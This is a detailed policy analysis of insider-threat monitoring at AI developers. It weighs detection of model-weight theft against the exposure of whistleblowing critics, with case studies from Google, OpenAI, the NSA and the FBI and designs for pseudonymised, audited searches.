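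Supporters of collecting less can draw part of their reply from the same work, which lets a developer choose different levels for weights and ideas, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas. Level 2 calls for whistleblower protection and for sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, but not yet for behavioural monitoring, though RAND's level 4 for weights would still call for monitoring some staff. A thief who has only the idea must also pay for the computing to train a model, while stolen weights can be used immediately. California also voids most non-compete agreements, so developers there already lose know-how whenever a researcher joins a rival.

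This reply is weaker against a state that has plenty of computing power and lacks only the technique. Dividing research among closed teams also makes internal criticism harder, because an employee who sees only one part of a project is less likely to notice that the whole is dangerous.

Conversations can also leak through hidden devices. From level 3, RAND recommends regular (for example, monthly) sweeps for them, like the one that found the recorder at OpenAI. Supporters would pay for more sweeps, since these collect nothing about anyone's opinions. But a company that kept fewer logs than OpenAI would have to rely more on cameras, fingerprints and the police to identify a suspect, and might take longer.

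People can also misuse a model without copying it. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They had used its models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it the day it found out. Guarding the weights would not have prevented this. Tighter control of the keys and a log of what each key was used for would probably have been enough, without studying the contractors' private lives.

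The hardest case is the people who administer the controls, because they set the bandwidth limit, sign the code that may decrypt the weights and decide who enters the enclave. At level 4, RAND recommends that staff with direct access meet standards like those of the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons. Supporters can accept this because they would rather closely monitor a few dozen people who agreed to it when they took the job than monitor several thousand.

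But some of those few dozen are likely to be safety researchers. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, requires full access to the weights and so fails RAND's level 3 rules. The researchers would have to move into an enclave or accept the closest monitoring in the company. Short access lists also let executives act against a critic without searching any records, by taking her name off the list and calling it a routine reduction. To guard against that, a developer could tie access to written criteria for each role, record a reason for every removal, and let anyone who loses access appeal to somebody outside their management.

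## Can monitoring tell a thief from a critic?

Under all four positions, a developer has some records about its staff and an analyst who must interpret them. If analysts could reliably separate thieves from critics, close monitoring would threaten fewer people and rules about purpose would be easier to enforce. The evidence suggests that software detects unusual behaviour fairly well but is poor at identifying the reason for it. Much of this evidence comes from simulated companies and nuclear security, although Google, which develops leading AI models, has published a test on its own staff.

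### Signs that thieves and critics share

The engineer's download of test transcripts would look the same in a log whether she meant to sell them or to report her director. Other records can be just as ambiguous, because thieves and critics both have to collect documents and pass information to someone outside the company.

| What the records show | Why a thief might do it | Why a critic might do it | What could separate them |
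|---|---|---|---|
| Reading many files, some from other teams | To find whatever is most valuable | To check whether other teams saw the same fault | Whether the files all concern one event |
| Saving documents to a private drive | To deliver them to a buyer | To keep evidence in case the company cuts off access | Whether they include weights or code that no complaint would need |
| Contact with outsiders | To arrange a sale | To ask a lawyer, regulator or journalist for advice | Who the outsider is |
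| Conflict with a manager | A grievance makes a bribe more tempting | The manager is the subject of the complaint | Very little |

Most of the evidence that could clear a critic of theft also identifies her as a critic. An analyst has to check who received her message to learn that it went to the attorney general and not to a rival company, and her employer then knows that she complained.

Official guidance encourages security staff to look for discontent. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* says in PM-12, its control on insider-threat programs, that some insider crimes often follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers and other colleagues", and that these precursors can guide "more focused, targeted monitoring efforts". Another NIST control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AT-2(2): Insider Threat*, has employers train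 staff to recognise and report possible signs in each other, including "inordinate, long-term job dissatisfaction" and attempts to get information that a job does not require.

NIST's claim is about what came before known crimes. Many thieves may have been unhappy at work even if few unhappy employees steal.

AI makes it easy to search everyone's messages for signs of unhappiness. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American membership organisation for people who work in intelligence and defence, recommends this with some caution. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) proposes that software flag early warning signs such as "tone changes in communication". It describes a category of "angry employees" who "may lash out or leak data in protest", citing a single case, of a Defense Intelligence Agency employee accused of trying to share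 classified information. It suggests that managers or human resources step in early with such employees. It also concedes that AI can misread behaviour and that sophisticated insiders can disguise theirs. INSA says companies should not treat every disengaged employee as a threat, but should evaluate every pattern of disengagement "through a risk lens". Under that policy, a company would evaluate a researcher who had lost faith in its leaders as a possible risk even if she had never mishandled a file.

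*Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis* (2025) goes further and looks for insider threats in the reviews that employees post on job sites. Its language models scored the sentiment of 385 reviews, some written by people and some by AI, and differed widely from human raters on only five. The models can evidently identify a reviewer's mood, but that doesn't show whether people who write bitter reviews are more likely to steal.

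### Why most flags fall on innocent people

Thieves are so rare that even a good detector mostly flags other people. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 5,000 staff, including 2 thieves and 100 critics. In one round of checks, its software flags 90 per cent of thieves, 10 per cent of critics and 1 per cent of everyone else.

| Group | Staff | Proportion flagged | People flagged | Share of all flags |
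|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 3% |
| Critics | 100 | 10% | 10 | 16% |
| Everyone else | 4,898 | 1% | 49 | 81% |
| Total | 5,000 | | 60.8 | 100% |

The software flags about 61 people, and about 59 of them have stolen nothing. Critics make up 2 per cent of the staff but 16 per cent of the people flagged.

Now suppose the company improves the software so that it wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of ordinary staff, and nothing else changes. The number of people flagged falls to about 17. The security team would welcome having far fewer cases to investigate, one in nine of which now involves a thief. But the same ten critics are still on the list and make up 60 per cent of it. A director who obtained the list and guessed that any name on it belonged to a critic would be right more often than not.

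Both results depend on the assumption that the software flags critics ten times as often as ordinary staff in the first case and a hundred times as often in the second. The true ratio could be lower, particularly if the software ignores tone and complaints. A company could measure it by having somebody outside the security team compare the list of flagged employees with the list of people who have complained. Google similarly checks that certain categories of employee are not over-represented in its own detector's results, though its researchers don't say which.

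Companies often quote accuracy, which obscures all this. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.96 per cent accurate, because it would be right about 4,998 of the 5,000 employees.

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory say that AI "should not be used for prediction of insider threat", because real cases are too few to learn from and a false accusation does too much harm. They take this position even for nuclear facilities, where a missed insider could be at least as dangerous as a stolen model. They are especially doubtful about software that gives each employee an overall trustworthiness score, and suspect it may be impossible to make such software perform well. They would still allow AI to point out unusual activity, as long as a person investigates before the employer acts.

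A human investigator may save an innocent employee from dismissal, but the investigation can still expose her. To clear the ten critics in the example, analysts would have to investigate all ten and might read their messages. Baweja and colleagues recognise part of this danger, warning that behaviour monitoring could enable "targeted harassment, unauthorized surveillance, or retribution" and recommending independent oversight of how employers use it. They also cite extensive evidence that people trust AI systems too much, so an analyst may start out believing that a flagged employee has probably done something wrong.

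### How well detectors perform

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most realistic published test, of a detector that Google has used since 2018. The detector learns from a year of logs which employees usually open each document, database table or internal website. It also learns who works with whom, from shared meetings, code reviews, managers and budgets. An employee gets a high score when she opens something that people in her position don't normally open. Google had too few examples of real attacks to train on, so the researchers paired one employee's profile with a file that another had opened and trained the detector to recognise the mismatch. The detector doesn't use the contents of files or what people write.

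Fifteen Google employees volunteered to act as attackers. For two weeks they used their ordinary access to look for secrets outside their own area of work, without taking anything out of the company. Some looked for AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. If analysts had investigated the ten people ranked most suspicious each day, and had recognised every attacker they investigated, they would have found three or four of the fifteen.

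Investigating ten people a day in a workforce of more than 100,000 means a false-positive rate below 0.01 per cent a day, far lower than the 1 per cent or more that Kantchelian and colleagues say is common in the research literature. At a company with 5,000 staff, the same rate would mean one investigation every two days. But two weeks at ten a day is at least 100 investigations, and more than nine in ten would have concerned somebody who wasn't part of the exercise, even though Google had planted fifteen attackers at once. Google would have caught 20 to 27 per cent of the attackers, so the illustrative detector, which caught 90 per cent of thieves, looks optimistic. Catching more would have meant investigating more innocent people.

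Facade also cannot detect a theft that looks like the thief's everyday work, and Google relies on other defences for that. An engineer who handles model weights every day could copy them without raising her score.

The same blind spot protects some critics. The engineer who copied test transcripts was using her own team's files, so a system like Facade would probably not have flagged her. A researcher who went through another team's files to find out whether it had concealed a dangerous result would look very much like one of Google's volunteers. Facade also discards an alert when several people with similar colleagues open similar files at about the same time. That should prevent alerts about employees who read a controversial memo when many of their colleagues do, but not about an employee who found it on her own.

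Language models can read messages as well as logs, which gives them more to go on and more ways to go wrong. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, simulated 51 days at a small company and asked ten models to find the insiders. The simulated staff included:

- Jax, a thief who copies files, compresses them and moves them out over several days, while keeping his messages deliberately neutral;
- Tasha, a disgruntled employee who writes passive-aggressive messages, logs in at odd hours and reads other departments' tickets, but takes no data;
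- Chris, whose account Jax hijacks after tricking him over the phone.

All ten models caught Jax, but eight also accused Chris, the victim. All ten had evidence that the suspicious session didn't match Chris's usual devices and that his normal work was continuing elsewhere at the same time. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 used this evidence to clear him. When Flynt gave the models records from before any insider had begun to misbehave, most wrongly flagged one of the 48 innocent employees. Llama 3.3 flagged 39, the most of any model.

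Newer models might well clear Chris, but a better model would still flag Tasha, because the benchmark counts flagging her as a correct detection. Apart from the night-time log-ins and the tickets, the only evidence against her is that she sounds resentful. A developer that chose its software by its score on this benchmark would get software that treats people like her as threats.

Tone also did not reliably identify the thief. Two models recognised Tasha's change of tone but missed Jax's, because he had been careful to sound flat. The other eight treated a change of tone as suspicious in both of them, so an employee could attract suspicion by sounding either angry or calm.

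A smaller test, *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), hid four threats among 381 ordinary log messages. Both language models tested found all four, but one also flagged slightly more than 10 per cent of the ordinary messages. An analyst using that model would have had to sort the four threats from about 40 false alarms.

Researchers rely on invented data like this because companies won't share employee records and few thefts are known. For years the standard test has been a synthetic dataset from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. Its simulated employees follow simple, repetitive rules. Kantchelian and colleagues warn that such predictable behaviour makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in a real company. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this by having AI agents play the staff of three 20-person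 organisations, with meetings, emails and 15 kinds of attack. Existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on the CERT data and 0.83 on the richer simulation. F1 combines the share of threats caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. All the detectors also did significantly worse when conditions differed from those they had trained on, which is a serious weakness for an AI developer that reorganises its teams and tools every few months.

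Better engineering can remove many false alarms. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes a system that cut them from about 80 a day to about 6 on the CERT data by requiring several kinds of evidence before raising an alert. A stricter comparison system raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but found almost none of the insiders. CERT is not a real enterprise dataset, though the study describes it as one, so these results are weak evidence of how either system would perform on an actual workforce.

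Analysts also need to know why the software flagged someone, because a flag based on a complaint should be treated differently from one based on a large download. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) tested whether explanations of such detectors held up on CERT data. In three of seven runs with detectors trained for the task, the result did not replicate. An analyst who trusted such an explanation might wrongly tell a reviewer that a complaint had played no part in a flag.

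### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In spring 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems. The company accused him of leaking, but he says a complaint about security was a major reason for his dismissal. The first report, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, relied on one unnamed person and could not establish what he was accused of leaking.

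Aschenbrenner gave his own account that June to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against foreign spies were far too weak. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Human resources then gave him an official warning, and he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy that he had gone to the board.

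The following spring, an OpenAI lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AI, his loyalty to the company, and what he had been doing when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Aschenbrenner says the company went through all his digital records and found that he had shared a document of his ideas about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers several months earlier. He says that he had removed a sensitive detail first, that colleagues often asked outsiders for comments like this, and that he sent it openly from his work account. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. The company also told him he had been unforthcoming during the inquiry, because he hadn't at first remembered who received the document. He says the company told him it would only have warned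 him about the leak if it hadn't already warned him over the memo.

OpenAI denies that he lost his job because of his complaint. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated his concerns and that raising them "did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star. She also disputed his description of the company's security and said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined, as CryptoSlate reported. That is hard to reconcile with his account, which places the incident after a memo he wrote as an employee. The two sides may have been talking about different incidents, or one of them may be mistaken.

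His account is much more detailed than the company's, but it may still leave things out. In *OpenAI #8*, a commentary published soon after the interview, Zvi cautioned that it was only one side of the story. Later coverage has added little. Fortune (2025) says only that OpenAI fired him after a "controversial year".

Both sides could be sincere. An executive might think that the memo's content was welcome, that sending it to directors behind management's back was misconduct, and that the leak was a second offence. Aschenbrenner would take the same reasoning to mean that he lost his job for complaining to the board.

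The public record doesn't show when OpenAI began to search Aschenbrenner's files, who asked for the search, or whether anyone suspected a leak beforehand. The order matters because a search that began before any suspicion looks like a hunt for a pretext, rather than an ordinary inquiry that happened to involve a critic. As with the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, outsiders also can't tell whether the company punished others for similar sharing. Aschenbrenner shared the document, by his own account, so better detection software would not have settled the dispute.

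### What three remedies would cost

A company could stop collecting the records that expose critics most, such as messages to lawyers and reporting channels. It could also ignore the tone of what people write, or keep alerts anonymous until there is evidence that data has moved. A thief could exploit each of these limits.

To exclude lawyers and reporting channels, the company would list their addresses and sites and set its software not to record traffic to them. The software would have to apply the list as it collects data, because filtering afterward can be too late. At the Food and Drug Administration, people saw the scientists' letters before anyone withheld them. Excluding employees by name would backfire, because the company would need a list of those who had contacted a lawyer.

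A thief could send stolen files to an accomplice at a law firm, or submit them through the reporting channel if an accomplice could read the submissions. Stealing model weights this way would be slow. With a limit of 25 megabytes a message, the most useful 100 gigabytes of a model would take 4,000 messages, which the company could count without reading any, but a valuable training technique would fit in one message. To measure how much these protections weaken detection, a company could ask volunteers to send out harmless marked files, some through protected addresses and some through ordinary ones, and compare how many its analysts catch.

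Google's detector, Facade, shows that such exclusions are workable in principle. For privacy reasons, Kantchelian and colleagues leave out personal accounts, general web browsing and meetings that staff mark as private. A thief gains little by hiding meetings from Facade, since meetings with another team help to explain why someone reads that team's files. For the same reason, an innocent employee who works with another team mostly in private meetings may look more suspicious than she should when she reads its files.

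Ignoring tone would probably weaken detection less. A careful thief can fake a neutral tone, as Flynt's did. In the hybrid framework's test on CERT data, email evidence of any kind contributed less than patterns of behaviour. Suppose that ignoring tone and complaints at the illustrative company cut the share of critics flagged from 10 to 1 per cent and the share of thieves caught from 90 to 80 per cent. In each round, the company would flag nine fewer critics and catch an expected 1.6 thieves instead of 1.8. A company that considered one stolen model catastrophic might still reject that trade-off.

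A thief who cannot hide his anger would benefit. He could feud with his managers for months and then copy files in amounts too small to trigger an alert, and the software would never connect the two. A company could reduce this risk by still acting on explicit threats of sabotage or violence when colleagues report them.

It is hard to measure how many more thieves a detector would miss if it ignored tone. One test is to run the detector on past cases with and without tone, keeping the number of investigations the same, and compare how many thieves it finds. This test will overstate the value of tone if analysts used tone to decide whom to investigate, because the thieves they caught will tend to be the angry ones. A second test uses volunteers who simulate theft, which avoids that bias, but the volunteers aren't really angry. A company would need to run both tests and treat a large difference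 between the results as a warning.

The strictest remedy is to give each alert a pseudonym and reveal the employee's name only once there is evidence that data has moved somewhere it shouldn't. Flynt's Tasha and a researcher who merely read widely and quarrelled with her director would stay anonymous. The engineer with the test transcripts would be identified because she copied 300 gigabytes to her laptop, so the rule gives critics who collect evidence less protection than those who only talk.

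Under this rule, analysts would also identify thieves later, or not at all. Google's volunteers were told not to take anything out of the company, so analysts would have learned none of their names, including those of the three or four they could otherwise have found. A real thief could read for months without being identified, photograph his screen, memorise what he could, and leave any copying until his last day. Because the useful part of a model could leave in minutes, the company would want software that blocks a suspicious transfer immediately, before anyone knows who started it. The company could measure the remaining losses by repeating Google's exercise with volunteers who were free to move harmless files. It would compare how much had left by the time it was entitled to a name with how much would have left if analysts had known the name from the first alert.

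Tests with attackers alone would still not show how often monitoring identifies critics. A company could ask a second group of volunteers to play critics, who would find evidence of invented misconduct and report it to a mock regulator. Analysts would investigate as usual, without knowing which volunteers were which. The company could then see how many thieves and critics the analysts identified, with and without each remedy.

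The exercise would need many more than fifteen volunteers, or several rounds. If it catches three of fifteen attackers, and each attacker acts independently, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. With so few attackers, the exercise would not detect the effect of a remedy that let one more thief in ten escape.

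## Do access controls and audit logs stop misuse by those in charge?

Even if a detector never flagged a critic as a thief, a chief executive could still ask the security team who wrote a critical memo. Access controls limit who can search monitoring data, and audit logs record what they searched for. Together they work fairly well against a curious or careless analyst, but less well against a leader who can supply a plausible reason for a search, choose the person who approves it and cut the staff of the office that reads the logs. AI developers publish little about how they control such searches, so the evidence comes from two US government agencies and from Uber, the ride-hailing company.

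### A design in six parts

A developer that wanted to bind its own leaders could combine six controls. In the order in which an analyst would meet them, they are:

1. Pseudonyms. Software replaces each employee's name with a code before an analyst sees a record. The analyst learns that K-4471 copied 300 gigabytes at 1:40 in the morning, and a separate encrypted table links K-4471 to the engineer.
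2. A case and a reason. To search the data, an analyst enters the number of an open case and the written grounds that the specimen rule requires. The software returns only the records named in the request.
3. A second approver. Someone else reads the request before the search runs. That person does not report to whoever asked for it, or to anyone the case could embarrass.
4. Unmasking. An analyst with evidence against K-4471 applies for the name. Several key-holders, at least one of them from outside the company, must agree before anyone can decrypt it.
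5. An outside copy of the access log. The system records every search, approval, refusal and unmasking, and sends a copy to an outside party within minutes.
6. Review. The independent reviewer reads a sample of the searches, checks the stated reasons against the case files and questions the analysts.

*Technischer Datenschutz für IDS und FDS durch Pseudonymisierung* (Flegel, Raabe and Wacker, 2009) proposed monitoring staff under pseudonyms so that German employers could detect attacks and fraud without improperly checking on their employees' performance and behaviour.

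Replacing an employee's name with a code doesn't always hide who they are. If K-4471 enters the fourth floor every morning and was away for the second half of August, a colleague can guess who it is. Changing the codes regularly helps, because an analyst can then connect only a few days of one person's records. *PEEPLL* (Zimmer, Burkert et al., 2019) calls this "limited linkability". But detectors like Google's learn from a year of each employee's habits, so they need to link records over a much longer period. A developer could let the software keep one permanent code per person and show analysts a new one for each alert.

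In an emergency, security staff can freeze K-4471's account immediately and request the engineer's name the next morning. She will probably call the help desk about the frozen account before then and give her name herself.

Employees could help check for misuse. *Multilaterally Secure Ubiquitous Auditing*, a design for logs that track people's movements, lets those people look up the entries about themselves. A developer could go further and tell employees who has searched their records, after a delay long enough to avoid warning a spy under investigation.

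US intelligence agencies call a similar step "unmasking". Their reports usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". According to ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the agencies, a reader who wants the name must show a need to know it. The agency documents each request. However, some of its staff can see the name all along, so the protection depends on them following the procedure, a dependence that cryptography can remove.

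### Splitting a key among three people

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing a secret number into shares so that a chosen number of people can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. For a developer, the secret number would be the key that decrypts the table of names.

The person setting up the system picks a second number at random, here 4, and forms the rule 7 + 4x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each key-holder receives one value of x and the rule's result for that value.

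| Key-holder | x | 7 + 4x | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of security | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Company lawyer | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| Outside key-holder | 3 | 19 | 8 |

The rule describes a straight line, so any two shares are enough to find the secret. If the head of security and the lawyer combine their shares, the value rises from 0 to 4 in one step. Going back one step from 0 gives −4, which is 7 modulo 11, the secret. For the lawyer and the outsider, the value rises from 4 to 8 in one step, and going back two steps from 4 also gives −4. For the head of security and the outsider, the value rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 a step, which leads to the same answer.

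On her own, the lawyer knows only that the value at x = 2 is 4. A secret of 7 with a slope of 4 fits that, but so does a secret of 0 with a slope of 2, or a secret of 1 with a slope of 7. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits with exactly one slope, so she can't work out the right one from her share, even with a faster computer. If the company wanted to require three people to agree, it would use a curve that takes three points to determine.

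In the simplest version, the key-holders reassemble the key, and anyone who sees it can then decrypt every name in the company. In a better version, each key-holder applies their share of the key to the encrypted name being looked up. The combined results reveal that name without anyone holding the whole key.

Biskup and Flegel's *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection* builds the threshold into the data to avoid relying on safeguards that a potential adversary might control. Suspicious events in the log supply the shares, and once there are enough, analysts can compute the name without anybody's permission. Without enough evidence, they could not reveal a name even if the chief executive ordered them to. But somebody has to decide in advance which events are suspicious. If reading another team's files counts, a critic who checks whether that team hid a dangerous result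 will supply the shares that identify her. Human key-holders can consider the circumstances, and a developer could require both their consent and a minimum of evidence.

Human key-holders can also collude. Suppose each of the three has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to an improper request, independently of the others. The chance that at least two give in is then 2.8 per cent. But the head of security and the lawyer both work for the chief executive. If they would either both give in or both refuse, the chance rises to 10 per cent, whatever the outsider does.

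The company can fix this by splitting the key in two, giving one part to the outsider and dividing the other among its own staff, so that no name can be unmasked without the outsider. Even if the staff always act together, the chance of an improper unmasking falls to 1 per cent, provided the outsider decides independently. The company then needs a deputy for the outsider and a sealed backup, because losing the outsider's part would make every name unreadable.

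### Making deletions visible

An executive who has improperly obtained a name may want to delete the record of the search. A tamper-evident log can't prevent the deletion, but it lets others detect it.

The log relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one comma produces a completely different hash. For the functions in common use, nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

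A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many log entries into one. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, called the root, remains. For a toy example with four entries, suppose the entries' hashes are 12, 45, 7 and 30, and the rule for hashing a pair is to multiply the left number by 3, add the right one and keep the remainder after dividing by 101.

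- 12 and 45 give 81.
- 7 and 30 give 51.
- 81 and 51 give 294, which leaves a root of 92.

Now an administrator replaces the third entry, the chief executive's search, with a harmless one whose hash is 9. The second pair then gives 57 instead of 51, and the root becomes 98 instead of 92. Anyone who wrote down the old root can tell that the log has changed. With this toy rule, the administrator could restore the root by also changing 30 to 24, but a real hash function makes such repairs impractical.

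Someone outside the company must also hold a copy of the root, because an administrator who controls both the log and the only copy can alter an entry, recalculate everything above it and leave a consistent log. A typical root is only 32 bytes and reveals almost nothing about the searches, which answers much of the worry that outside oversight would expose whom the company suspects. An inspector can later check whether a particular entry belongs to a log of a million entries by recalculating a path of only 20 hashes.

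A root shows that somebody changed the log, but it can't restore what they deleted. The design therefore sends the outside party the whole log, encrypted so that they can open it only during a review. If the system sent this copy only at midnight, an administrator could delete the record of a morning search before it was sent. The system could prevent this by withholding search results until the outside party had confirmed receiving the log entry.

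### A chief executive looks for the author of a memo

Someone argues in an unsigned memo on a shared drive that the company misled its board about a failed safety test. The chief executive asks the head of security to find out who wrote the memo.

| Control | The chief executive gives his real reason | He says that the memo leaked trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms | The head of security sees only codes | The same |
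| Case and reason | Stopped: criticism is not a ground for opening a case | Only recorded: software can't check whether the reason is true |
| Second approver | Has nothing to approve | May stop it by asking what leaked and to whom |
| Unmasking | Nobody applies | The key-holders should refuse unless the evidence shows that K-2093 sent secrets out |
| Outside log | Keeps the refused request | Keeps the reason and the name of whoever gave it |
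| Review | The reviewer can ask why he tried | The reviewer can compare the reason with what happened next |

Someone in charge who wants to identify a memo's author is hardest to stop when his excuse for searching is partly true. If the memo quotes confidential test results and a journalist has a copy, there is a real leak to investigate, as there was at the Food and Drug Administration. The approver can still narrow the search, for instance to transfers of the memo to outside addresses, and exclude the list of people who edited it. If the author sent the memo to the journalist herself, the narrower search will still identify her.

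A false reason looks the same as a true one when someone enters it, but later events can help the reviewer tell them apart. A company that believed it had lost trade secrets would normally try to recover them or warn its partners. If it did neither, and moved the author to another team within a month, the reviewer would have good grounds for suspicion.

A reviewer who reads only a sample of searches may also miss the improper ones. If the hunt for the author takes six searches and the reviewer reads a random 5 per cent of all searches, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the six is only about 26 per cent. A small program can do without sampling. At the rate in Google's test, a company with 5,000 staff would open about 180 investigations a year, few enough for one reviewer to read every file.

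### Going around the database

The chief executive may not need the monitoring database to identify the memo's author. The shared drive records who edited the memo, and the mail server and badge system keep their own records. All of these use real names, and an administrator can open them. Managers may also recognise the author's style, and an AI model could compare the memo with documents that employees have signed. None of this would appear in the access log unless the company had connected those systems to it.

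A developer can close some of these routes by removing the administrators' standing access to the original systems and sending those systems' logs to the same outside party. It can also treat asking an internal model to identify an author as a search that needs a case.

Copies of records are harder to control. An administrator who maintains the database can export a month of records for testing and keep them, and anyone allowed to view the records can photograph the screen. An outside reviewer could plant records of a fictitious employee and watch for people who know about her without having searched for her. This catches only people who act on the fake records, so it would probably miss a director who wants to identify one real critic.

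### What the NSA found about its own staff

In August 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, about intentional misuse of its surveillance powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) reported 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003. At least eight involved a spouse, lover or former partner.

| How the misuse came to light | Cases |
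|---|---|
| The person admitted it or took a polygraph test | 5 |
| A review of audit logs | 4 |
| The target suspected it | 1 |
| The letter doesn't say | 2 |

Log reviews could catch misuse quickly. A member of the military searched for six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later. Misuse that nobody caught in the logs could stay hidden for years. One employee listened to women's phone calls from about 1998 to 2003, until one of the women told a colleague she suspected he was listening. Another reported in 2011, shortly before a polygraph test, that he had looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004. The software had blocked him from looking up his own home number because it belonged to an American.

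Seven of the 12 retired or resigned before the agency disciplined them. The letter mentions one decision not to prosecute and no prosecutions.

Twelve cases in more than ten years is a small number for a large agency, but it includes only the misuse that somebody found and confirmed. Confessions and polygraph tests revealed more of this misuse than the logs did. A private company can't count on confessions, and US law generally forbids private employers from requiring polygraph tests.

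None of the 12 cases involved a superior ordering a search. That may be because it didn't happen, or because such a search looks like ordinary work to an auditor. A search for a girlfriend's phone number is unrelated to an analyst's duties, but a search requested by a director comes with a reason and a case number. The letter is therefore good evidence that log reviews can catch personal snooping, but almost no evidence that they can catch misuse by leaders.

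### FBI searches before and after the reforms

The FBI's experience is a better test of the design, because the bureau introduced several of the same controls one after another and government lawyers counted the violations. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, which also brings in messages to and from Americans. FBI staff may search their part of this collection for an American's name or email address only to find foreign intelligence. They need specific facts that make the search likely to find it, and they must keep the search narrow.

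For years many FBI staff did not follow these rules. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), improper searches in 2020 and 2021 covered people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The staff had no specific facts to suggest that these searches would find what the law allowed them to look for. Many other violations were accidental, because the software included Section 702 data in every search unless the user remembered to exclude it.

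The table combines the inspector general's figures with the latest count from ODNI. The failure rates are the share of searches the Justice Department reviewed that did not meet the legal standard.

| Year to November | Searches about Americans | Failure rate | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Not given | Users already had to record a reason, often from a menu |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% | Section 702 data left out by default; lawyers approve large batches; users write reasons in their own words |
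| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% | The deputy director approves searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Not given | Penalties for repeated negligence; users write the reason before the search runs |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) | A lawyer approves every search about an American, and the Justice Department audits all of them |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Not given | |

The counts exaggerate the change somewhat. If one name in a batch belongs to an American, the FBI counts the whole batch. A single investigation of foreign hackers also accounted for most of the increase in 2021. Even so, both the number of searches and the failure rate fell substantially.

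The inspector general did not try to measure what each reform achieved. The new default setting had a major effect, and a court found no other apparent explanation for the first steep fall. Much of the improvement therefore came from preventing accidents. Lawyers' approval seems to have mattered most for batches of searches. Reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches from 2019 to 2021, but only two after lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023.

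Requiring users to write a reason also helped, probably by making them think before they searched. The earlier menu worked less well because users could pick a standard phrase without having any facts to support it. In the year after April 2024, reviewers examined about 9,089 searches about Americans and found 68 that failed the legal standard. Of these, 37 contained typing errors, 13 were too broad and 18 had too few facts to support them.

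An AI developer could expect similar controls to prevent most careless searches. The figures are weaker evidence on deliberate misuse, because reviewers mainly judge whether the facts a user gives would justify the search. Reviewers can question the user and look at the case file, but someone who invents a consistent story may still pass as compliant.

### How people got past the FBI's controls

Some FBI staff used workarounds to read search results without entering a reason, so the bureau began to require the reason before the search. One employee labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid giving a reason. By November 2024, the FBI had decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six, including this one.

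A more serious gap came from the software. A filter let users pick out the people in contact with a surveillance target, which amounted to a new search, but the system did not record it. The Justice Department's lawyers, who can't log in to the system and rely on the FBI for logs, learned of the filter in about August 2024. They thought most of these searches would probably have met the legal standard, but without records nobody can check. An outside copy of the log would have missed the searches too. A developer's reviewer would need to watch analysts at work and test the software, as well as read its logs.

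It is also hard to keep leaders out of the approval process. The 2024 law bars political appointees from approving batches or sensitive searches, such as those about politicians and journalists. The FBI counts only its director as a political appointee. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career employee, but the bureau had appointed him to a career post, so he could approve sensitive searches. The inspector general found no breach of the ban. A company that copied the rule would have to control who fills the approver's post, since a chief executive could give it to an ally.

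Bongino's predecessor, Paul Abbate, told the inspector general that he had refused several requests for sensitive searches. The FBI couldn't give details because it records only the requests it approves. For a company worried about misuse by its leaders, refusals are among the most useful entries in the log, because they may be the only evidence that an executive tried to identify a critic and failed.

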